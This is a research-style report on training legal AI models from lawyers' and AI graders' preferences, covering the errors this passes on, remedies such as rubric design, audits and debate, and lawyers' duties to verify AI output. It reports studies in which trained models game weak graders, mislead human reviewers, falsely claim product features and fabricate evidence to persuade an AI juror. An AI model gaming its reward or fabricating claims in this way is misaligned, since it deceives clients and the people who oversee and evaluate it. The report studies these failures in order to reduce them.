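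Training on lawyers' preferences can remove a minority reading even when no lawyer has made a mistake. Suppose four of six lawyers prefer an answer that dates discovery of the rust to day 10, and two prefer one that dates it to day 1. The reward gap is 0.69, and at $\beta = 0.1$ training multiplies the odds of the majority's reading by 1,024. A policy that had given each reading half the time would then give the majority's 99.9% of the time, and a client who received it would not learn that a third of the lawyers disagreed. In the Thai study, none of 26 AI graders reproduced the strict examiner's reading, which is evidence that grading can lose a minority view. It is an inference from the formula that training would then remove that view from a legal model's answers.

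Judges who work outside their specialty or jurisdiction may make the same errors because they rely on the same general knowledge. Lawyers who know the commercial code's phrase "discovers or should have discovered" might all reward an answer that applies this test to the tank contract, which says only "discovers", and their agreement would seem to confirm the answer. This too is an inference, which a developer could test by having specialists and other lawyers judge the same pairs.

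A change in the law can make every judge's earlier preference wrong at once. In June 2026, a lawyer would rightly have preferred an answer saying that the European Union's logging duty for exam-grading systems would apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed the duty in July, but the Bradley-Terry calculation doesn't use the date of a comparison, so training on that preference now rewards a wrong answer. This risk follows from how training works, though its size in legal models is unknown.

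When an AI grader supplies the labels, its tendencies affect every pair it judges. LexReward's reward models learned partly from the scores of a single AI model. The shared errors of AI panels are well documented outside law, and the Thai study found a shared blind spot in law. Any estimate of how much these errors affect a trained legal policy is again an inference.

### How well do reward models predict legal preferences?

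LegalRewardBench (Huang et al., October 2026) measures how well reward models and AI graders predict legal preferences. It contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions, written by about 30 models. The tasks range from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, and either a fixed rule or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers. Five master's students in law then spent 560 hours checking which answer in each pair was better.

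The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, chose the preferred answer in 86.85% of the pairs. Giving it a reference answer raised this to 91.81% and reduced its errors from about 175 pairs to 109. The best fine-tuned reward model chose the preferred answer in 78.25% of the pairs.

Yue and Vance's results suggest that a judge's errors are dangerous when they cluster in one kind of question, which an overall score doesn't show. GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 7% of the pairs that test legal knowledge but on 27% of those about decisions, such as how long a criminal sentence should be. A policy trained on its verdicts would get a much less reliable signal about decisions than its overall score of 83.66% implies.

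LegalRewardBench is also easier than real legal disputes, because the researchers kept a pair only if the human and automatic judgments agreed. This removes contested cases along with labelling mistakes, so a grader could do well on the benchmark and still handle questions like the meaning of "discovering" badly. In a separate check of 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed with each other, and with the automatic preference, about 80% of the time.

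Huang and colleagues then tried to train better legal reward models. GPT-5.2 scored answers against reference answers, and the researchers turned the scores into about 39,000 preference pairs, including 6,000 from the LegalΔ data. They trained two small models in two ways, either to output a numerical reward or to write a verdict.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 75.69% | 65.78% |
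| No training, with reference answer | 82.26% | 71.11% |
| Trained to give a number, 6,000 pairs | 68.44% | 73.03% |
| Trained to give a number, 39,000 pairs | 72.95% | 72.58% |
| Trained to write a verdict, 6,000 pairs | 76.15% | 63.82% |
| Trained to write a verdict, 39,000 pairs | 78.96% | 70.81% |

The gains were limited and inconsistent. Training the models to give a number improved Qwen2.5-7B by about seven points but made Qwen3-8B worse, and using six times as much data brought no further improvement. Labelling errors may be part of the reason. Even with reference answers, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer in about 11% of the benchmark's pairs, so it probably mislabelled some training pairs too.

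Graders that scored better on the benchmark also tended to choose better answers on other tests. The researchers had a small model write four answers to each question in two other Chinese legal tests, then had different graders each pick one. Claude Opus 4.5's choices averaged 54.29, against 51.02 without selection. The choices of the lowest-ranked reward model they tried scored 50.94, no better than without selection. Each test had only 50 questions, so small differences are unreliable.

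### When the reward rises and the answers don't improve

Training against a grader raises the share of answers the grader accepts, including wrong ones. If training continues long enough, the reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the model being trained exploits a specific fault in the grader.

Measuring this requires questions with known answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems, using AI graders that saw each solution but not the answer key. The table shows the smaller model's results on new problems after 150 training steps.

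| Grader | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Better graders accepted fewer wrong answers, but even the best one in the table accepted more answers without the model getting more right. Rewarding the smaller model only for truly correct answers (the true reward) didn't produce a detectable gain either, so its flat score under the best grader may only show that the training was too short. However, its accuracy collapsed under the weakest grader and not under the true reward. The larger model gained 5.4 percentage points with the true reward but didn't clearly improve with any AI grader.

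One accepted solution correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A legal equivalent would be an answer that discusses both meanings of "discovering" well but gets the deadline wrong.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model grade its own maths answers and trained it on the results. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The wrong answers that passed became shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the higher pass rate. Graders from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

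Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning step by step. The pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap between it and the accuracy $a$ is at most $1 - a$. At 20% accuracy, the gap could reach 80 percentage points, and it reached about 74. In a test where the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only 8.6 points. Legal models are therefore probably most exposed on the questions they often get wrong.

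Newer and larger models can exploit a weak grader too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to exploit a weaker grader's systematic errors, and its maths got worse. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) is closer to law in that it studied tasks without an answer key. With ordinary AI graders, the training reward kept rising while scores from a stronger AI grader began to fall. The stronger grader may also make errors, so this is weaker evidence than a fall in accuracy measured against known answers.

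### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

The experiments above mostly measure whether training leads models to fool AI graders. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also leads them to fool people. They trained one model on questions about long stories and another on programming problems. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story or ten minutes to judge each program.

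After the model was trained, people approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of its answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in two versions of the story test, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The trained model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers.

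A later check cast doubt on much of this. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, found that the reward model in the story test was never given the story. The software also cut the policy's copies of the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. When the three researchers repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

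With full stories, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the sign of reward hacking disappeared. It was also absent when they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, so the missing text doesn't fully explain why it had appeared. They repeated only one of the three settings and didn't rerun the human study. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment measured how often ordinary training leads to it.

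Wen's team told Chandna, Fluri and Carroll that it had limited the information on purpose, because real reviewers can't read everything. The three critics object that the original paper didn't mention this. The flawed setup is still a useful warning for legal work, because a lawyer who has two minutes to compare two memos and doesn't open the cited cases is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the story.

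*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants trained to please their users. In each scenario, the user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest option. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed that this option had the feature in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it knew that the feature was missing or unsuitable, it made the same claim in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards.

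The model's statements had become less closely tied to its own probabilities, though those probabilities suggest that it hadn't become confused about the products. A model trained on clients' immediate satisfaction might similarly tell the tank buyer that the text message was valid. Lawyers who judge answers on a client's behalf have different incentives from a shopper, so Liang and colleagues' figures can't predict how a model trained on lawyers' preferences would behave.

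The experiment closest to law is in Wei, Desai and colleagues' (2026) *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. It used 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade an AI juror to convict, using a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in the juror's estimated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

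The smallest model raised a juror's starting probability of 10% by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Its fabricated claims also rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, although they hadn't trained on either task.

Logical argument, like misrepresentation and fabrication, was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest strategies, so training didn't discourage the dishonest ones. Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. When Wei and colleagues afterwards asked the models whether the invented claims were true, versions from later in training were worse at recognising the inventions.

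None of these experiments tested legal advice. The Old Bailey study tested advocacy, and AI models served as both the juror and the auditor that counted the fabrications. In a direct test, lawyers would judge legal answers a model wrote before and after training, and researchers would compare their verdicts with those of specialists who had time to read every source.

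## What reduces the errors that training passes on?

The right remedy depends on the error. Adding more lawyers, for instance, doesn't correct a preference they all share. Developers can change the answers a reward model learns from or how they add up rubric points, or they can help lawyers judge more accurately and check the results afterwards. Researchers have tested only some of these methods on legal tasks.

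### Declining to answer when the source is missing

A research tool that fails to find the right statute should tell the user, but graders who like confident, complete answers teach it to guess. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, created training data to correct this. They named their benchmark LegalRewardBench, and a month later Huang and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated collection of Chinese answers.

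Franzone's team used 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each paired with the passage of the Victorian Criminal Charge Book that answers it. Four AI models answered every question using only ten passages from the book. In half of the tests, the ten included the supporting passage. In the other half, the researchers removed it and everything else on the same topic, so that no other passage could supply the answer.

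The researchers ranked declining to answer (abstention) above any attempt when the passage was missing, and below any attempt when it was present. They ranked two attempts by whether the passages supported them, then by correctness, then by completeness. Rewarding both behaviours matters because a model rewarded only for abstaining could learn to refuse everything. Yue and Vance's strict grader had a similar effect on questions about former capitals.

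The other passages also affected how often the models guessed. The models correctly declined to answer 95% of the time with random passages, but only 74% of the time with passages from a keyword search. A model advising the tank buyer without the contract would therefore be more likely to guess if its search had returned cases about written notice than cases about burglary.

### Balancing the lengths

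When the passage was missing, the preferred refusals averaged about 12 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 104 for the rejected attempts. A model can learn to tell such answers apart by length alone. DPO's scoring makes this worse because it adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each token lowers the total, so short answers tend to score higher.

Franzone and colleagues therefore had a small model, Ministral-8B, write longer replacements for the short answers. A nine-word refusal became two or three sentences explaining why the passages were insufficient and which sources would help. They then used DPO to train another copy of Ministral-8B to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. They also trained some versions on ContextualJudgeBench, a general collection of answers based on retrieved documents.

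| Training data | Correct choices on the legal test pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| General pairs | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General and legal pairs | 66.0% |
| Legal pairs, balanced for length | 81.8% |
| General pairs and balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

The best version gained 25.6 percentage points, while the unbalanced legal pairs on their own added only 2.6.

But the rewriting changed more than length. Half of the original pairs contained an attempted answer and an unnecessary refusal, and in these Ministral-8B replaced the refusal with a confident answer that ignored the passages. The researchers also rewrote the test pairs in the same way, so the trained model may have learned to recognise the rewriter's style. On ContextualJudgeBench's own test pairs, the model scored 72.7% after training with the balanced legal data and 73.7% with the unbalanced data. The 25.6-point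 gain therefore probably overstates how much balancing would help with answers from a real research tool.

Developers could apply the same idea to lawyers' comparisons by adding pairs in which the better answer is shorter. This works only if the lawyers still recognise the better answer. When Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length in JudgmentBench, lawyers chose the supposedly excellent answer less than half the time.

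### Housing law and the missing legal errors

The training also helped with US law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%, a gain of 16.2 points. Before training, the model answered "yes" almost every time, so it was right on every question whose answer was yes but on only 0.3% of those whose answer was no. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions. Those two rates imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, so the real gain may be closer to 13 points.

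Much of the improvement came from correcting this tendency to choose "yes". Two Qwen models gained only 2.6 and 2.2 points on the housing questions. Ministral-8B gained 4.3 points on 117 US bar exam questions, which could easily be chance in such a small test. The training seems to have helped one model compare a conclusion with the statute it was given, but there is little evidence that it improved legal reasoning.

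The model would not have learned much legal reasoning from this data in any case. Of the 1,220 pairs, 957 were judged on whether the model should answer at all, 169 on whether the passages supported the answer, and only 56 on correctness and 38 on completeness. On ContextualJudgeBench, the trained model still did no better than chance at recognising the more complete answer.

AI graders also labelled every pair. When three other AI models repeated the labelling, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same, but that agreement doesn't rule out errors that all four models share. A lawyer who spent 15 minutes on each of the 94 correctness and completeness pairs could check them all in about three days. Franzone and colleagues didn't test whether their reward models help another model write better answers.

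### Withholding credit for steps built on a mistake

A rubric can reward an answer for building on a mistake. Suppose a rubric gives three points for counting the tank buyer's 14 days from discovery, two for calculating the deadline and two for raising the problem with the text message. An answer that counts from delivery, does the arithmetic correctly and raises the problem with the text message gets four of the seven points, although its deadline is useless to the client.

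Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, developed a way to withhold such credit. Before training, an AI model reads the question and the rubric and marks which criteria depend on others. The dependencies form a structure somewhat like the Korean issue trees. During training, an AI grader gives each criterion a score $p$ between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is that the answer meets the criterion. If criterion B depends on criterion A, the method replaces B's score with

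$$q_B = p_B\,[\,q_A + (1 - q_A)\lambda\,]$$

Here $q_A$ is the adjusted score for A, and $\lambda$ is the share of B's credit that remains if A fails. Lv and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when B applies only if A is met. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the points available.

The table compares this probabilistic method with three others for two answers about the tank. One answer counts from delivery, and the grader gives it 0.1 for the starting point and 0.9 for each of the other two criteria. The other answer correctly counts from discovery but explains this badly, so the grader gives it 0.4 for the starting point and 0.9 for each of the other two. The deadline criterion depends strongly on the starting point.

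| Scoring method | Counts from delivery | Counts from discovery, badly explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted sum | 56% | 69% |
| Probabilistic method | 37% | 56% |
| No credit for the deadline if the starting point scores below 0.5 | 30% | 43% |
| Whole answer fails if the starting point scores below 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The probabilistic method scores the two answers 19 points apart, compared with 13 for the ordinary sum. If both answers were marked as failing, GRPO would have no training signal.

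Lv and colleagues tested the method on PLawBench's case-analysis questions, using 200 for training and 50 for testing. The scores are averages of three training runs.

| Model | Ordinary sum | Strict cut-off for dependent criteria | Probabilistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |

The probabilistic method raised both models' scores by about seven points, while the strict cut-off lowered them. The gain was still about six points when Gemini graded the answers with PLawBench's own instructions. But the test had only 50 questions, and AI graders produced all of these scores. Lv and colleagues also had people compare answers, but they judged how well an answer seemed to fit the rubric, not whether an expert would consider it correct.

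Lawyers can get part of the benefit by writing the dependencies into the criteria and still adding up the points as usual. For example, a rubric could say "award these two points only if the answer counts from discovery". When the researchers tried this approach, the average score across legal, medical and writing tasks rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the probabilistic method. Neither method helps if the rubric leaves out an important issue or if the grader wrongly accepts the first step.

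### Failing an answer for one fatal error

Some mistakes, such as telling the tank buyer to wait until day 30 before sending a letter, should outweigh everything else in an answer. Chen and colleagues' LexRubric only deducts points for a serious fault, so strengths elsewhere in the answer can offset it.

*KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work in several fields, uses a stricter rule. An answer that misses any mandatory criterion scores zero. One that meets them all gets at least 40% and can earn the rest by meeting less important criteria. Each mandatory criterion must name a specific mistake with a real consequence, such as missing the liability clause in a contract review.

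*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a narrower version in training. Its rubrics group the criteria under broader headings, and each heading ends with a "failure clause". In a medical rubric, for example, one such clause gives no credit under its heading to an answer that delays urgent care, whatever else the answer contains. The answer can still earn points under other headings.

Lv and colleagues' strict cut-off removed credit only from dependent criteria, and it applied to ordinary steps in an argument as well as to serious errors, so their results don't show that automatic failure is a bad idea. Automatic failure makes most sense for errors that are disastrous and easy to detect. A program can look up whether a cited case exists, so a developer could fail answers that cite invented cases without relying on an AI grader's opinion. The probabilistic method is safer for a mistake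 about when the 14 days began, because the grader may be unsure.

A rule against fatal errors also works only if the grader detects them. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reports that every model in the Polish exam scored zero for its use of legal provisions, yet the AI grader gave their judgments high marks. Lawyers would first have to agree on a list of fatal errors, but Nagl notes that examiners often disagree about which single mistakes should be enough to fail a script.

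### Giving credit for other defensible answers

Reference answers make AI graders more accurate, but they can teach a model that only one route is acceptable. Nagl recommends giving points for arguments instead of results, and writing separate scoring paths where one decision makes later steps unnecessary. If an answer takes a route that the rubric's author didn't foresee, the grader should send it to a human examiner.

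The tank dispute shows why the separate paths need careful scoring. Suppose a rubric gives four points for deciding when the buyer discovered the defect and six for discussing whether a text message is "written". An answer that argues well that the buyer discovered the defect on day 1 can stop there, because the notice would then be late even if a text message is "written". If the grader scores this answer out of ten, it gets 40% for a defensible argument, but if the grader scores it out of four, it gets full marks for less than half of the work.

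Dividing by four during training could also push the policy towards whichever reading lets it stop sooner. This is a realistic risk, because the Korean model learned to mention fewer issues even though its scheme gave it points for mentioning them. Nagl leaves the choice of total to the examiner. For legal advice, a rubric could require both issues on either path, since the client needs to know about the text message regardless.

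Dependent credit conflicts with the German rule on follow-on errors. If a student's first decision is wrong, an examiner may not penalise later reasoning just because it follows from that decision. A student who wrongly counts a deadline from delivery should therefore still get credit for correct arithmetic, but the probabilistic method would remove most of that credit. Both approaches are reasonable. The German rule suits exams, which test what a student can do, and dependent credit suits advice to clients, who need the right deadline.

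The probabilistic method also cannot represent alternatives. If the AI model that marks the dependencies makes "discovery was on day 10" a condition for later points, an answer that argues well for day 1 loses credit at every later step. A condition such as "gives a defensible date for discovery" would avoid this. Nagl found no study that tested an AI grader on defensible alternatives or follow-on errors.

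### Keeping the lawyers' disagreement

Many preference datasets record only the majority's choice. Xu and colleagues, who compared disagreement among annotators with dissents in court, want developers to keep and publish every annotator's judgment. They cite a study of two general preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Plain mistakes explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

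Recording each lawyer's vote, rather than only the winning answer, changes what a reward model learns. If four of six lawyers prefer answer A and all six votes are used in training, the training penalty is lowest when A's reward is 0.69 higher than B's. If the dataset records only that A won, the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows. Training then pushes the model to favour A as strongly after a four-to-two vote as after a unanimous one.

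This corrects the reward model's overconfidence, but strong training on even that gap can produce a policy that almost never gives the minority's reading. The developer also needs to reward answers that explain the disagreement. For the tank, lawyers could compare an answer that commits to day 10 with one that explains both dates and advises the buyer to plan for the earlier. Some of the lawyers who favour day 10 would probably still prefer the second answer as advice.

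Xu and colleagues also suggest recording ratings and written comments, because a lawyer who can only choose between two answers can't say that both are acceptable. Their paper reports no new experiments, and the evidence they cite doesn't come from law. A developer who keeps every vote also keeps the mistaken ones, and so still has to ask dissenting lawyers for their reasons and sources.

### Having another model criticise the answer

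A lawyer with two minutes to judge an answer may miss an error that another AI model could point out. The most elaborate way to use a second model is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an early comparison with AI judges, found that debate worked better than hearing one model argue for an assigned answer. Debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but otherwise the results were mixed.

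In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about claims on ten scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, but it did not improve when they heard only one model.

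The debate clearly helped people correct false beliefs, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Results for AI judges were inconsistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. We therefore can't assume that debate will help an AI grader just because it helps people.

A single critique may achieve nearly as much as a debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had AI judges decide whether solutions to coding and logic problems were correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The critic didn't help in the other two pairings, where it was about as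 good as the judge at spotting wrong solutions.

The judge also had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In law, for example, if a critic objects that the Texas construction case doesn't support an answer about text messages, the lawyer should read the case before marking the answer down, because critics can also invent problems. A developer could first test whether a critic catches more planted errors than lawyers do alone.

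Every claim in Carro's debates was true or false, and a program could check Elasky's solutions. But in a legal debate, such as one about what "discovering" means, each side may have a defensible argument, and declaring one debater the winner would hide that. It would be more useful to ask the lawyer which arguments held up under criticism and whether the answer dealt with them.

The closest legal evidence comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A default judgment is one that a court grants because the defendant didn't respond. The researchers built an assistant that checks each case against fixed legal requirements and cites the documents behind its recommendations, then tested it with 66 law students. On requirements that involved extensive document searches, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. These are the largest gains, and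 the students were reviewing court files rather than scoring answers for training. Still, the result supports giving reviewers specific objections with sources to check.

### Auditing a random sample

Even good training data leaves errors that nobody thought to look for. Developers can find some of them by having experts review a random sample of the trained model's answers and giving them enough time to read every source. The sample has to be random because one drawn from complaints would include only the errors that users noticed.

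If a share $e$ of all answers contains a certain error, the probability of finding at least one case in a sample of $n$ answers is

$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

For a 2% error rate and a 95% probability, $0.98^n$ must be no more than 0.05. This gives $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.98 = 148.3$, so the experts need 149 answers.

| Error rate | Answers needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
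| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Reviewing 149 answers at half an hour each would take about 75 hours. Finding no errors would be good evidence that the error rate is below about 2%, but would not prove that there are none. Finding rare but disastrous errors this way therefore takes many hours of review.

The calculation assumes that experts recognise every error. If they catch only 80%, a 2% error rate looks like 1.6%, and they need to check 186 answers. Nagl describes how exam boards use hidden scripts with known scores to detect graders whose standards have drifted. An auditor could similarly mix in answers with planted errors to estimate how many errors the experts miss. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so this estimate could be too low.

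A random sample can also miss errors concentrated in a small topic. Suppose 1% of a model's answers concern electronic notices and half of those are wrong. These errors appear in 0.5% of all answers, so the experts would have to check 598 randomly chosen answers for a 95% chance of finding one. If they sampled only answers about electronic notices, five would be enough. This is another reason to check each important topic and jurisdiction separately.

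An audit of court decisions shows how much ordinary review can miss. The researchers who studied default judgments examined 188 debt collection cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted judgment. They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, and another 10% had inconsistencies that required a smaller award. An audit of this size can reveal a common error but can't measure its frequency precisely. If the cases were a random sample, the true rate of major defects could be from about 2% to 8%.

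When experts find an error, the developer has to trace it back to the training data. A single wrong verdict may need only a correction, but if the rubric is wrong, the developer has to rescore every answer judged under it. Correcting the data doesn't change a model already trained on it, so the developer also has to retrain the model and audit it again.

A change in the law, such as the European Union's postponement of its logging duty for exam-grading systems, makes an earlier audit out of date even if the model hasn't changed. If the developer records the jurisdiction and date of every comparison, rubric and reference answer, it can find those that rely on the old rule and ask lawyers to judge them again. The new audit should sample questions affected by the change, because a general sample might contain none of them.

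## What must a lawyer check before relying on an AI answer?

A lawyer must at least open the sources, confirm that they support the points they are cited for, and look for anything important that the answer left out. Under professional rules, the lawyer is responsible for the answer no matter who or what drafted it. A developer's audit can't replace these checks because it only estimates how often a model makes mistakes, and the lawyer needs to know whether a particular answer is right.

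### Duties in the United States

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national lawyers' organisation, writes model rules of conduct that nearly every state has adopted in some form. In July 2024 its ethics committee applied these rules to AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory because states discipline lawyers under their own rules. But *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists similar guidance from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which tells lawyers to understand what generative AI can and can't do before using it for a client.

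Lawyers must understand the AI tool they use as part of their duty of competence. Under the duty of supervision, managing lawyers must set clear policies on how their firm may use AI and make sure that staff follow them. The duty of candour forbids lawyers from making false statements of law to a court and requires them to correct any they have made. Before filing an AI draft, they must therefore check it for invented citations, misstatements and missing controlling authority.

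Confidentiality limits what a lawyer may type into an AI tool. Some tools learn from what users enter and could reveal it to others, so the ABA committee requires the client's informed consent before a lawyer enters client information into such a tool. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. Entering the information may also weaken privilege, which normally keeps a client's communications with a lawyer from the other side. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York held that conversations with chatbots were not privileged.

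A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes instructing the tool may charge for that time and for the time spent reviewing its draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. The committee added that charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable when the work is much faster. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes most of the opinion but argues that it is wrong about fees. An obvious objection to the committee's view of flat fees is that clients agree to pay for a result, however long it takes.

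Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a paper filed in a federal civil case certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer can't delegate this duty. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a New York lawyer who let other people use the lawyer's login to file papers that the lawyer hadn't written or reviewed. The court treated leftover AI text in the papers as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned the duty.

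Courts consider each lawyer's part in a bad filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

### England and Wales, and Ontario

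The leading English decision is *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court dealt with two cases together. In the first, a trainee barrister cited five non-existent cases in a claim for temporary housing. She also wrote that a statute required the council to provide housing during a review, when the statute only says that it "may". The second was an £89.4 million claim against a bank, in which the client used AI for legal research and the solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers.

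The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or address a court. Such sources include the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, official law reports and the databases of reputable publishers. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for work they take from a trainee.

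The court had grounds to start contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to, partly because the barrister was very junior and the supervisors' role also needed investigating. It referred the barrister and the solicitors responsible in both cases to their regulators, and warned that its leniency was not a precedent. Its powers range from public criticism and costs orders to referring a lawyer to the police. Managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers can expect to be asked what they did to prevent such errors.

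The guidance quoted in the judgment is just as strict. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, warned in January 2024 that accidentally misleading a court with AI material would still be incompetent and grossly negligent. Under the Solicitors Regulation Authority's conduct rules, solicitors remain accountable for work that others do for them. The judges' own guidance, updated in April 2025, describes AI as a poor way to find new information that the user can't verify independently, though it may help remind users of material they already know. Further rules may follow. Ziua News' *Inteligența artificială a inventat legi și declarații folosite în instanță* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council has recommended that witnesses in civil cases declare that AI did not generate or influence the essential content of their statements.

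Ontario's civil procedure rules require a lawyer who files a factum (a written argument) to certify that every authority listed in it is authentic. A southern US state amended its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A certificate makes it harder for a lawyer to plead ignorance, but it adds little to the duty that lawyers already have. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered a special AI certificate and decided against it.

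### What checking involves

Suppose an AI tool drafts a letter for the tank buyer's lawyer and cites the Texas construction case as proof that a text message is "written" notice. The lawyer should find the decision in an official or reputable database and confirm its name, court and date. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* did not do this. When the court asked for copies of the cases, the lawyer had ChatGPT summarise them, and ChatGPT invented the summaries as well as the cases.

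Next, the lawyer has to read the relevant part of the decision. The Texas court did not decide whether a text message would be enough, so the lawyer has to change the letter. A citator shows whether later courts have criticised or overruled the case, and the contract shows whether Texas law applies. The lawyer also has to compare the facts in the letter with the client's documents, since the analysis depends on the buyer having sent the text on day 20.

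Finding what the draft omitted takes the most legal knowledge. The draft may not mention that the 14 days could have started on day 1, and checking its citations won't reveal this. If the case reaches court, American lawyers must disclose controlling authority that goes directly against their client, even if the other side has missed it. English solicitors must tell the court about the relevant cases they know of.

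A lawyer still has to take these steps after an AI model has checked the draft. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, the defendant's lawyer ran a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations personally. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in the brief didn't exist. In a Louisiana case described in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI.

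AI checkers are useful for deciding what to read first, but a citation that passes may still be wrong. In Verma's tests, GPT-5.4 missed about 40% of the citations that pointed to the wrong page. Asking an AI tool to be careful isn't a reliable safeguard either. A British tax tribunal suggested telling AI tools not to answer when unsure, but the High Court of Justice doubted that this would materially reduce the risk.

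### Does the duty depend on the task and the tool?

Opinion 512 says, in a passage quoted by the legal data company Vaquill, that how much a lawyer must check depends on the generative AI tool and the task. A list of possible arguments needs little verification, because the lawyer will research the promising ones anyway. A tool made for legal work may also need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good reason to trust it from experience.

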